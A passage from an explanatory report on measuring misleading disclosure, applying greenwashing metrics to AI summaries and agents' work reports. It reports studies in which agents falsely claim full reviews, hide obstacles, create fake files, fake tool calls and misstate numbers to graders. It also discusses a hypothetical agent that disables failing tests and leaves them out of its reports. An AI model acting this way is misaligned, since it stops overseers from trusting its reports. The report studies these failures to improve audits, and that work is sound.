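- **Emphasis:** the amount of text about favourable facts minus the amount about unfavourable ones, divided by the total for both.
- **Order:** the share of favourable–unfavourable pairs in which the favourable fact comes first.
- **Specificity:** the share of the source's numbers that the summary leaves out.
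- **Framing:** the average of an LLM judge's labels for each fact, which are +1 if the wording favours the goal, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against the goal.

The distortion on each feature is the score with the goal minus the score without it. For example, suppose the migration agent writes two reports that both contain three pieces of bad news (F1 to F3) and three of good news (F4 to F6). The neutral report alternates between bad and good news, starting with F1, and gives 60 words to each kind, in neutral language. For the second report, the agent's prompt tells it that its operator wants the manager to approve the software. This report puts all the good news first, gives it 80 words against 40 for the bad news, and describes two of the six facts in favourable language.

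| | Neutral report | Report with a goal | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emphasis | 0 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Order | 0.33 | 1 | +0.67 |
| Framing | 0 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

A disclosure index would treat these two reports as equally good, because both disclose the same six facts.

Real models behaved somewhat like this. Giannouris and colleagues tested 12 model configurations and found that the models included more than 98% of both favourable and unfavourable facts on average, whether or not they had a goal. But with a goal, the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by an average of 11 percentage points. The framing score rose by 0.20, equivalent to one fact in five changing from neutral to favourable wording. The change in framing was statistically significant for all 12 configurations, and the change in order was significant for 11.

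The effects were largest in media, workplace and financial scenarios and close to zero in legal ones for most models. Neither larger models nor those that reasoned before answering were consistently more neutral. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest average distortion, although GPT-5.4's framing score rose by 0.20.

These results make order and framing more promising measures for AI summaries than for company reports, which have no neutral version for comparison. However, a model that spins equally under both prompts gets a distortion score of 0, so the test would not detect a problem if the migration agent wrote Report A both times. Like an unweighted disclosure index, the scores also don't account for how much each fact matters. The near-complete disclosure may not carry over to agents' reports, because six supplied facts are much easier to include than the important facts in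 a long activity log.

In a smaller experiment that varied the reward for caution, *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, the same tasks under prompts that emphasised either caution or competence. The model hedged more and made fewer confident mistakes when the prompt emphasised caution. An agent's report might likewise change if the task appears to reward completion rather than accurate reporting.

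To test that, an evaluator could have a model write several reports from the same finished activity log under each incentive. The evaluator could also keep the prompt fixed and change one fact in the log, such as whether the rollback worked. If the reports sound equally positive either way, the manager can't judge from their tone whether the rollback worked. Nobody appears to have run either test on agents' reports.

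### Whether true but misleading text changes minds

Spin matters because it can change what readers believe. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested a model that argued for conspiracy theories in conversations with people. Restricting the model to true statements cut its effect by about two-thirds, but it still raised belief by 8%. The researchers think it selectively emphasised suggestive facts and left out context. In the same experiment, a model arguing against the theories had a larger effect, reducing belief by 21%.

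*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which people or models tried to persuade someone to choose an answer. In many conversations, the persuaders made true but misleading statements, almost always alongside false ones. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%) contained misleading statements and no false ones. In that setting, a fact-checker would have caught a false statement in nearly every misleading conversation, though not necessarily the most misleading part. Judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category, another reason to compare outputs directly instead of asking a judge whether one text is misleading.

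### Spin in medical summaries

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models pass on spin from their sources. They used 30 cancer-trial abstracts that described the treatment too favourably, although the trials had found no statistically significant benefit on their main measures. Researchers had previously rewritten each abstract without the spin. One rewrite changed "as effective as comparator B" to "not more effective than comparator B".

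Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely a treatment was to benefit patients. Human experts in an earlier study had rated treatments 0.71 points higher when the abstract contained spin. All 22 models showed a larger difference, including those that were good at recognising spin. Many could recognise it when asked to look for it. Average accuracy was 67%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 97%.

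The models then summarized the abstracts in plain language. Three LLM judges rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin. This suggests the summaries kept the spin, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The judges were susceptible to spin, and the difference depended more on which model judged the summary than on which wrote it. The pairs also differed in more than wording, since some rewritten abstracts added results that the originals had left out. Human readers would give a better estimate of how misleading the summaries were.

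This result is a problem for evaluators because a faithful summary will repeat any spin already in a company's report or an agent's own notes, and an LLM judge may not flag it. Yun and colleagues found that prompts could reduce the effect, for example by telling the model whether an abstract contained spin. Comparing the summary with the underlying data would avoid relying on the source's wording.

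### Overgeneralisation in science summaries

Models can also add exaggeration that wasn't in the source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

- from a specific group to a whole category, as when "the patients in this trial" becomes "patients"
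- from the past tense to the present, as when "reduced" becomes "reduces"
- from a finding to a recommendation.

In one trial, specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Output from Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", omitting the doses and the 26-week period.

The odds of containing a broad conclusion were twice as high for AI summaries of abstracts as for the abstracts themselves. For full medical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high for AI summaries as for summaries by human experts. Those experts were writing for other doctors, so the comparison may make human writers seem more careful than they generally are. University press offices, for instance, have more reason to exaggerate.

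Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds that a summary would contain a broad conclusion. On 100 medical abstracts, DeepSeek broadened the conclusion in 29 summaries with a simple prompt and 67 with the accuracy prompt. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number fell from 14 to 8. Because the effect differs between models, an evaluator should test each combination of model and prompt.

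Some of the changes Peters and Chin-Yee counted are harmless, since people often describe well-supported findings in the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the evidence justified the broader claims; they used the source text as the standard because a reader who asks for a summary wants to know what the source says. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up, suggests that models may overuse unquantified claims such as "patients benefit" because they treat such claims as more credible than people do.

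A limited search found no direct replication of Peters and Chin-Yee's or Yun and colleagues' experiments on 2026 models, but newer studies have found related problems. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The paraphrases changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings, depending on the model. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one case, a radiologist had suggested a lung disease as a possible explanation, and the model's rewrite stated it as the explanation.

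Repeated rewriting made the problem worse for medical text. Claude 4.5 Haiku raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This matters for AI agents that summarise their own notes several times during a long task, because "the rollback should work" could gradually become "the rollback works".

Belem and colleagues measured certainty by asking a model which of two sentences sounded more certain, then asking again with the order reversed. People agreed only weakly on the same comparisons (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the differences in certainty are a matter of opinion. But the model's answers matched the average human judgement better than a typical person's did.

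*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures overstatement in longer reports that combine many sources. One AI agent searched the cited documents for evidence that supported each conclusion, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored from 1 to 5 how much the conclusion overstated the combined evidence. The researchers consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading. On one set of research questions, 27% of conclusions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

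The ranking differs from Peters and Chin-Yee's, in which Claude models stayed closest to their sources. The two studies used different models, tasks and scoring methods, so doing well at summarising single abstracts is weak evidence that a model will represent mixed evidence fairly.

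## Comparing company claims with emissions and violation records

Vague wording and an upbeat tone are only warning signs of greenwashing. Measures of decoupling compare what a company says with evidence of what it did, and how much they prove depends on who produced that evidence. A rating agency's opinion may rest partly on the company's own reports, but a company has much less control over a regulator's list of fines.

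### The peer-relative score

The most widely used measure of greenwashing comes from *Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures* (Yu, Luu and Chen, 2020). Lublóy and colleagues found it in 30 of the 111 studies they reviewed. The measure classifies a company as a greenwasher if it publishes a lot of data on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters but performs poorly on them.

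For disclosure, Yu and colleagues use a Bloomberg score that runs from 0.1 to 100 and rises with the amount of data a company publishes, from its carbon emissions to attendance at its board meetings. For performance, they use Asset4, a rating from 0 to 100 that Thomson Reuters supplied at the time. Companies in their sample averaged 33 for disclosure and 58 for performance, so subtracting one from the other would mean little. They standardise both scores first:

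Peer-relative score = (*D* − average *D*) / SD of *D* − (*P* − average *P*) / SD of *P*

*D* is the company's disclosure score, *P* is its performance score and SD is the standard deviation across the sample. A company that is one standard deviation above average on disclosure and half a standard deviation below average on performance scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A negative score suggests that a company understates its achievements, which researchers call brownwashing.

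The sample covered 1,925 large non-financial companies in 47 countries and territories from 2012 to 2016. Their average score was 0.04, but this doesn't measure how common greenwashing is, because subtracting the averages moves the result towards 0 in any sample. Companies with more independent directors and more institutional investors had lower scores, and Yu and colleagues conclude that scrutiny deters greenwashing. They estimate that 1% more independent directors means 0.85% less greenwashing, though it isn't clear how to interpret a percentage change in a score that averages about zero.

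A more basic problem is that the Bloomberg score gives companies the same credit for disclosing bad news as good news. A steelmaker that has a terrible record and publishes every embarrassing figure gets a high greenwashing score, which it could lower by publishing less. If it published nothing, Yu and colleagues would treat the company as missing data.

Combining three subjects in one score can also be misleading. Japanese companies averaged 11 out of 100 for governance, compared with 51 for the whole sample. The governance rating reflects whether a company's systems make its directors and executives serve long-term shareholders. A Japanese company that reports its pollution fully and accurately could therefore look like a greenwasher because of how its board works.

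### Industry differences and rating disagreement

The score compares each company with the whole sample, so a mining company is compared with software companies as well as other mining companies. Suppose that disclosure averages 40 across all companies and performance averages 50, both with a standard deviation of 10. Mining companies average 50 for disclosure, perhaps because regulators ask them to disclose more, and 45 for performance. A mining company that is average for its industry then scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

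Yu and colleagues saw this pattern in their results, with the highest average scores in materials (0.15), energy (0.15) and utilities (0.12). Before looking for causes of greenwashing, they subtracted each industry's average from its companies' scores. This brings the ordinary mining company back to 0, but it doesn't account for how much companies within an industry differ. If mining companies' disclosure scores have a standard deviation of only 2, a company that scores 54 is an extreme case in its industry. Yet if its performance is average for a mining company, its adjusted score would be only 0.4.

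Lublóy and colleagues recommend standardising the disclosure and performance scores within each industry. Only two of the 30 studies did so, although 22 controlled for industry in their later analysis. Most studies also didn't weight environmental, social and governance matters the same way in both scores, which Yu and colleagues considered necessary. If the weights differ, a company that is strong on the environment and weak on governance, in both its reporting and its conduct, can appear to disclose more than it achieves just because the disclosure score gives more weight to the environment.

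Rating agencies also disagree about performance. They cover different topics, measure the same topic with different indicators and give the topics different weights. Suppose a company's disclosure is 0.5 standard deviations above average. If one agency rates its performance 0.8 above average and another rates it 0.4 below, its peer-relative score is −0.3 with the first rating and +0.9 with the second. Repeating the analysis with several ratings would reveal the disagreement, but not which agency was right.

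According to Lublóy and colleagues, Ghitti and colleagues (2023) went further and treated disagreement between ratings as a sign of greenwashing. They compared companies' percentile ranks in ratings from Newsweek, Refinitiv (which took over Asset4) and S&P, reasoning that a company is more likely to greenwash when raters disagree about its performance. Lublóy and colleagues are sceptical because agencies disagree mainly about what to assess and how to measure it, so an honest company can also receive different ratings.

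Even if the agencies agreed, their ratings would not be fully independent evidence, because the agencies rely heavily on what companies publish. Lublóy and colleagues describe six studies whose measures are even less independent, because they count a detailed, quantitative description in a company's report as evidence of substantive action. A company could score better on such a measure by inventing a figure.

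### A relative score hides a shared fault

Standardising the scores has another consequence that matters for AI. In a hypothetical group of AI agents, each agent reports the share of its tasks it completed, and an evaluator checks the reports. The agents claim to have completed 80% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, but they actually completed 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

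| | Claimed | Achieved | Plain gap (points) | Peer-relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agent | 80% | 60% | 20 | 0 |
| Agent P | 90% | 60% | 30 | +2 |
| Agent Q | 75% | 40% | 35 | +1 |
| Agent R | 80% | 80% | 0 | −2 |

The average agent overstates its success by 20 points but still scores 0. Agent R's claim is accurate, but its score makes it look too modest. Agent Q exaggerates more than Agent P but gets a better score, because agents' results vary more than their claims, so a one-point drop in results affects the score less than a one-point increase in the claim. If every agent raised its claim by another 10 points, the gaps between claims and results would all widen, but the scores would stay the same.

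Researchers who study companies accept these drawbacks because a Bloomberg score and an Asset4 rating have no common unit. An agent's claimed and actual success rates are both percentages, so an evaluator can subtract one from the other and report the gap in percentage points. The relative score could still help someone decide which agents to check first, but it shouldn't be the only published result.

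The claim and the result must cover the same tasks. The evaluator should also count false successes and false failures separately, because they can cancel out in an average gap. Suppose Agent R attempted 100 tasks and reported 80 successes and 20 failures. If ten of the reported successes had failed and ten of the reported failures had succeeded, its gap would still be 0.

### Claimed and actual emissions cuts

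Claims and results can also be compared in tons of carbon dioxide. Electric utilities reported cuts to a voluntary US registry while their combined emissions rose, which Lyon and Maxwell use as an example of greenwash. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) found that joining the registry had no significant effect on changes in a utility's carbon intensity. An early version of the research found that emissions increased at about 60% of the participating companies, according to Grist's *Some disturbing findings on the U.S. DOE's voluntary climate registry program*.

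The whole industry showed a similar contrast. By 1999, 100 power companies had reported reductions from more than 450 projects, according to a document by NRDC, an environmental campaign group. The industry's carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 20.3% since 1990.

The registry's rules made this possible. A company could choose which projects to report, and it could measure a reduction against either a past year or an estimate of what it would otherwise have emitted. For example, if a utility's emissions rose from 10 million tons to 11 million, but it estimated that they would have reached 12 million without its new equipment, it could report a cut of 1 million tons. Lyon said in the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007) that the companies weren't lying but "taking advantage of lax and inconsistent reporting rules".

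In a later paper, *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014), the same researchers measured the gap for each company, using 396 annual observations of 54 utilities that took part in the registry between 1995 and 2003. They estimated actual emissions from the fuel consumption that utilities must report to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. They multiplied the energy in each fuel by its carbon content, which is about 1.8 times as high for coal as for natural gas, then converted carbon to carbon dioxide. Power stations had no practical way to capture carbon at the time, so nearly all the carbon in the fuel ended up in the air.

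They then calculated:

Deviation = (reported reduction − actual reduction) / reported reduction

A utility that reports cutting emissions by 100,000 tons but cuts them by only 80,000 has a deviation of 20%. If it cut them by 130,000 tons, the deviation is −30%, which means it understated the cut. If its emissions rose by 50,000 tons, the actual reduction is −50,000 tons and the deviation is 150%.

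The average deviation was only 2.5% and the median was 5.5%. Many utilities reported their cuts fairly accurately, while others overstated or understated them. A researcher who looked only at the average would have seen almost no problem.

A median deviation of 5.5% also means that in half of the observations, the actual cut was at least 94% of the reported one. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that emissions rose at 60% of participating companies, because a company that reports a cut while its emissions rise has a deviation above 100%. The papers may measure changes from different starting years. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to cite them as evidence that companies misreport than as evidence of how much they typically misreport.

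Dividing by the reported reduction also distorts comparisons between companies. A utility that claims a reduction of 100,000 tons and cuts nothing has a deviation of 100%. One that claims a reduction of 10,000 tons while its emissions rise by 90,000 has a deviation of 1,000%, although both are wrong by 100,000 tons. A company that claims no reduction can't be scored, because the formula would divide by zero. Publishing the gap in tons alongside the percentage would make these cases easier to interpret.

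Kim and Lyon found more overstatement among utilities whose output was growing, and suggest that these companies needed regulators' goodwill to expand. Some of the link may be automatic, because a growing utility burns more fuel, which shrinks its overall cut, while its claims about individual projects stay the same. They control for changes in emissions, which should reduce this problem. Utilities in states that had deregulated electricity were more likely to understate their cuts, especially when profits were low, perhaps because they didn't want investors to think they were spending too much on the environment.

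The same formula can also be applied to numbers in an agent's report, though nobody appears to have tested this use. If the migration agent claimed to have cut run time by 70% when the real figure was 37.5%, the claim's deviation would be (70 − 37.5) / 70 = 46%. Report A's figures are all correct, so each has a deviation of 0 and the report would pass this check.

### Fines that companies don't mention

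An audit can also start from a company's violation record and look for what its reports left out. *Financial constraints and corporate greenwashing strategies in China* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used data on environmental penalties for all listed Chinese companies in 2017 and 2018. According to Lublóy and colleagues, the study matched the penalties with the companies' reports and counted a company as greenwashing if it did not disclose a penalty.

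This method requires no performance rating, damage prices or judgement about tone. Bernini, Giuliani and La Rosa (2023), in *Measuring greenwashing*, argue that researchers can't tell real greenwashing from hypothetical greenwashing unless an outsider, such as a campaign group or the media, has accused the company of misleading people. Xia and colleagues' approach partly avoids this problem because a regulator has established that the company broke a rule, and anyone can check whether the company's report mentions it. The approach still doesn't prove that the company meant to mislead, or that readers would have cared about the fine.

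A small fine for late paperwork counts the same as a large one for poisoning a river, unless the researcher weights the penalties. The method also can't detect greenwashing by companies that have no penalties, however much they pollute. Lublóy and colleagues add that it is of little use in countries with strict disclosure rules and a free press, where companies typically disclose all their penalties.

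In the migration example, the two tests that failed before the agent disabled them are the closest equivalent to a penalty. Reports A and B don't mention these tests, so both fail this check, while Report C passes. Report B fails even though its selective disclosure magnitude is a neutral 0. An evaluator could apply the check to any serious event in an agent's log, although this use is untested.

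Ghitti and colleagues also used violations, but combined them with a rating from Refinitiv, according to Lublóy and colleagues. They counted a company as greenwashing if its rating was above the median for its industry that year and it met one of three conditions:

- it had at least one environmental violation
- its number of violations was above the industry median
- its total fines were above the industry median.

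The choice of condition can change the result. Suppose companies in an industry typically have two violations and $50,000 in fines. A highly rated company with one violation and a $5 million fine would count as greenwashing under the first and last conditions, but not under the one based on the number of violations. Using the median also means, again, that a fault shared across an industry can be missed. If most companies in an industry break the law four times a year, a company with four violations isn't above the median.

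The rating is a bigger weakness. Ghitti and colleagues meant it to represent a company's stated environmental commitments, but they used Refinitiv's controversies score, which is based on scandals in the media. A high score means few scandals, so their measure tends to pick out companies whose violations the press missed, whatever those companies said about themselves. If a newspaper exposed a violation, the company's score could fall below the median, and the company would no longer count as greenwashing. According to Lublóy and colleagues, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead pair violations with frequent use of green terms in a company's reports, which is closer to the intended comparison because the words come from the company.

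### What a sound audit needs

Records of a company's conduct vary in how independent they are of the company. The utilities in Kim and Lyon's study filled in their own fuel returns, but a company officer had to sign them, an accountant had to certify them, and false returns could lead to significant penalties. The voluntary registry had none of these safeguards during the period they studied. According to *Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* (Lewis, 2025), the government finalised rules for certification and independent verification in 2006 and proposed to rescind them in 2025. For an AI agent, the equivalent safeguard is a log that the agent can't edit.

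A company can appear to cut emissions by selling a power station. E&E News' *'Unrig the data.' How utilities embellish carbon cuts* describes how American Electric Power sold a huge coal plant but kept the plant's emissions in its totals for earlier years, so its reported emissions fell even though the plant kept running under new owners. The auditor should also remove a sold plant from the earlier totals, so that the totals being compared cover the same plants.

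Which emissions an auditor counts can greatly affect the result. EDGI's *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026) uses mandatory US records to trace emissions to parent companies. In 2023, reported US emissions fell to 2.58 billion tonnes for direct emitters, such as power stations, and rose to 4.65 billion for suppliers, such as companies that sell fuel for others to burn. An auditor who checked a fuel company's claims against only its direct emissions would miss most of the emissions from its products.

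A company's claim and its emissions record should cover the same period, because companies can choose a flattering starting year. Lublóy and colleagues describe a measure by Cenedese and colleagues (2023) that calculates how much of a target a company had already met when it announced it. If emissions were 100 in the starting year and 85 when the company announced a target of a 30% cut, it had already met half of its target (15 / 30). That result doesn't prove greenwashing, because a company that had made real cuts before setting its target would get the same one.

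Li, Zhong and Shahab (2025) studied heavily polluting Chinese companies from 2014 to 2020 and found that penalties reduced greenwashing. If this effect is real, a company fined several years ago may now report more honestly, so an auditor should compare the fine with reports from the period when the company should have disclosed it.

Kim and Lyon preferred fuel records to chimney monitors partly because turbulence can make the monitors read 10% to 30% too high. A steady error has a limited effect on an estimate of change, but a small shift in the error can have a much larger one. Suppose emissions fall from 10 million tons to 9.5 million. If the monitor reads 10% high in the first year and 12% high in the second, it shows a fall from 11 million to 10.64 million, which is a cut of 360,000 tons instead of 500,000. A company that reported its cut accurately would then seem to have exaggerated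 it.

Cohen and Rouen found that a large majority of S&P 500 companies revise their annual emissions disclosures, and that more than 135 million tons went unreported. Auditors should state which version of the figures they used and avoid accusing a company over a gap smaller than the likely error.

The same applies to automatic checks of AI work. If a checker wrongly rejects 10% of completed tasks and never accepts a failed one, an agent that completes 80 out of 100 tasks and reports that number accurately will appear to have completed only 72. The agent will seem to have exaggerated by 8 percentage points, entirely because of the checker's errors. The evaluator can estimate this error by having people recheck a random sample of tasks.

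Comparing companies' disclosures with their penalty records can mislead when some regulators penalize more violations than others. Suppose two provinces each have 100 companies that pollute equally. A strict regulator fines 50 companies in one province, and 20 of them don't disclose it. A lax regulator fines 10 in the other, and 8 don't disclose it. Undisclosed fines are more common among all companies in the strict province (20% compared with 8%), but fined companies are more likely to hide them in the lax one (80% compared with 40%).

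The auditor should therefore divide by the number of companies with a penalty and report how often each regulator inspects. This still leaves out polluters regulators never caught. An AI evaluator can avoid much of this problem by checking a random sample of agents' reports, including those that no user complained about.

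## Comparing AI reports with source documents and activity logs

An environmental regulator records only the violations it finds, but an AI agent's log can record every command the agent ran. An evaluator with the log can check each claim in the agent's report and look for important events that the report omits. The evaluator can check an AI-generated summary against its source documents in the same way.

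### The audit in six steps

1. Preserve the record.
2. List the facts that matter to the reader, without looking at the report.
3. Split the report into separate claims and look for evidence for each one.
4. Mark the claims that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support.
5. Mark the listed facts that the report leaves out.
6. Publish the errors and the omissions as separate results.

The full sequence is a proposal, but recent studies of coding agents have used most of its steps.

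The record of an agent's activity has to include any work the agent delegated. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents review sets of files. Some agents launched helpers called subagents, whose activity the software stored separately, so the researchers collected those logs too. Without them, an evaluator could wrongly conclude that an agent had skipped a file that its subagent had read.

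The record should also show which version of the work each piece of evidence concerns. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pushed a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". The system had passed a health check, but the check covered an older version without the fix.

Agents must not be able to alter the activity log. According to Smyth and colleagues, the independent evaluator METR examined an incident in which AI agents hacked infrastructure belonging to Hugging Face, an AI company. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

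For the second step, before running any agents, Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files and recorded the lines needed to find each one. They confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it. These checks guard against blaming an agent for missing a defect that nobody could have found.

Reading the report first can mislead the person checking it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in which an automatic grader flagged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating on coding tasks. After skimming the runs, peralice at first believed the model's explanations and suspected that the grader was wrong. But the code showed that the model had misstated the numbers its solutions used, and the differences materially affected what the solutions did.

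In the third and fourth steps, evidence supports a claim only if it covers the same thing under the same conditions. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the real program. The plugin passed, and the agent reported that it should "start normally". When the user tried it with the real program, it hung.

Some claims will remain unresolved because the record is incomplete. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. For 56 of these, the surviving records weren't enough to establish what had happened. An agent's admission doesn't prove that a claim was wrong or unsupported, since a model may back down from a correct claim when a user objects.

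### Applying the audit to the migration reports

The log supports all seven claims in Report A, so the report would pass an accuracy check. But the fifth step shows that the report omits the duplicate customer records (30 points), the disabled tests (25) and the untested rollback (15), which together account for 70 of the 100 points.

| | False or unsupported claims | Share of importance omitted |
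|---|---|---|
| Report A | 0 of 7 | 70% |
| Report B | Depends on the task | 100% |
| Report C | 0 of 3 | 30% |

Report B claims only that the migration task is finished. That is true if the manager asked the agent just to move the records, but false if the task included testing the rollback. An evaluator who has the log but not the original request can't tell whether the claim is true.

Averaging the accuracy and coverage scores would hide which one is low. Report A's claims are 100% accurate and cover 30% of what happened, weighted by importance, for an average of 65%. A report with 80% coverage but only half its claims correct would also average 65%. The manager would need to ask the first agent what else had happened, but couldn't rely on what the second had already said.

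An evaluator could also write down what a typical reader would infer from each claim, then check whether that inference is true. This would catch Report A's true but misleading claim about the tests. Readers draw different inferences, so the evaluator should report these results separately from the literal errors.

### How often agents overstate their work

Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. One researcher judged the claims and another verified the judgements, so an independent team might judge some claims differently.

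The researchers studied the kinds of error in a separate set of 339 claims that agents had conceded were wrong after users challenged them. About 69% overstated the success of the work. For example, one agent raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the page still requested only 100 results. The other claims misreported an observation, gave a faulty technical explanation or credited evidence to the wrong source or version. Users can challenge only the errors they notice, so the proportions may differ among unnoticed errors.

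Smyth and colleagues tested 12 models on five file-review tasks, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's input limit, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent or a subagent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

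In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. It admitted that the review was incomplete in only about one in five of these runs. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Runs with an unread file | False claim of a full review* | Gap not disclosed* | Gap disclosed* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
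| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |

*Share of the runs with an unread file. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

Counting both false claims and undisclosed gaps, 59% of Claude Opus 5's reports were misleading, compared with 76% of Grok-4.6's. Counting only false claims would rank Grok-4.6 far ahead of Opus 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures come from only 40 runs because it refused the three code-based tasks.

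Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed even more, 77%, but their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete.

Using subagents improved the agents' work more than their reporting. In a further experiment with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers required agents to use subagents in half of the runs. The agents generally read more files in these runs, but 83% to 100% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model. A main agent that passes on a subagent's claim without checking it can add an error to its own report.

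These rates apply to demanding reviews and shouldn't be taken as rates for everyday tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed large collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies.

Agents can also hide obstacles. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents broken tools, missing files and other constraints. The agents often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source without saying so, and several models created a fake file. Because the researchers had introduced these problems themselves, they knew what the agents needed to disclose in an honest report.

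### What the reports leave out

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reader fails to learn from agents' reports, which checking for false claims doesn't measure. They turned facts from the agents' logs into questions, such as what had failed or which risks remained. They then gave one copy of a language model the agent's accumulated reports and another copy the full record, and asked both the same questions.

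Across 37 coding tasks and 4,799 questions, the model scored 52.0% with the reports and 92.7% with the full record. The agents scored 93.6% when the researchers asked them directly. The agents therefore had most of the missing information but left it out of their reports.

The gap remained in 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem. The score at the final stage was 57.1% with the reports and 91.9% with the full record. In one case, an agent working on Django, a web framework, noticed that a password change could cause a server error for some users on a second device. Its progress reports didn't convey the condition that triggered the error.

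Some of this gap is harmless, because a short report has to leave things out. But the gap was still 36 points when the researchers kept only the questions that two models both considered relevant to supervising the work. They also gave a model the full record and had it rewrite the reports at the same length. The rewrites raised the score by about eight points, so the agents could have told readers more in the same space. Most of the gap remained, perhaps because closing it would take longer reports.

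Human annotators examined a sample of the missing information and found that the largest category was facts the reports mentioned without enough detail. Adding another bare mention had no detectable effect on the scores, but adding evidence from the log improved them. This is a good reason not to count a vague hint as disclosure.

A raw count of omitted actions is much less useful. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 real sessions and found that reports mentioned about one action in 11. The proportion didn't depend on whether the session later needed human correction. Most readers wouldn't want a list of every file an agent opened, so a report can omit 90% of actions and still be excellent.

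The same study compared what agents planned, did and reported. The reports weren't generally closer to the plan than to the work, but the more the work departed from the plan, the more the reports favoured the plan. An evaluator should therefore look closely at steps that the agent planned and then dropped, such as a rollback test. The researchers drew no conclusions about how often the reports were false, because the model they used to check claims didn't agree well enough with human judgements.

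None of these studies calculated a selective disclosure magnitude. Xu and colleagues' gap measures how much information is missing, but not whether the missing facts are worse or more important than the ones reported. An evaluator could find out by weighting the questions by importance before reading the reports.

### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, covers errors and omissions separately. One test uses an automatic classifier to find training episodes in which the final report contradicts what the model did. In a shared set of training tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.16% and 0.30% for other recent models.

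These rates are far below the 37% that Yang and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Anthropic's classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions, and its rate covers all episodes, including those in which the model may have had nothing to hide. Yang and colleagues counted any report with at least one false or unsupported claim. The decline between Claude models is more informative than the absolute rate, although it shows only that clear-cut contradictions became rarer.

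Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated investigations of each model, with a Claude model as the judge. The judge separately scored false claims of completion, important omissions and failure to disclose the tested model's own bad or lazy behaviour. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models, but its scores on both kinds of omission were broadly similar to those of other recent models. Combining these results into a single honesty score could have made this look like a general improvement.

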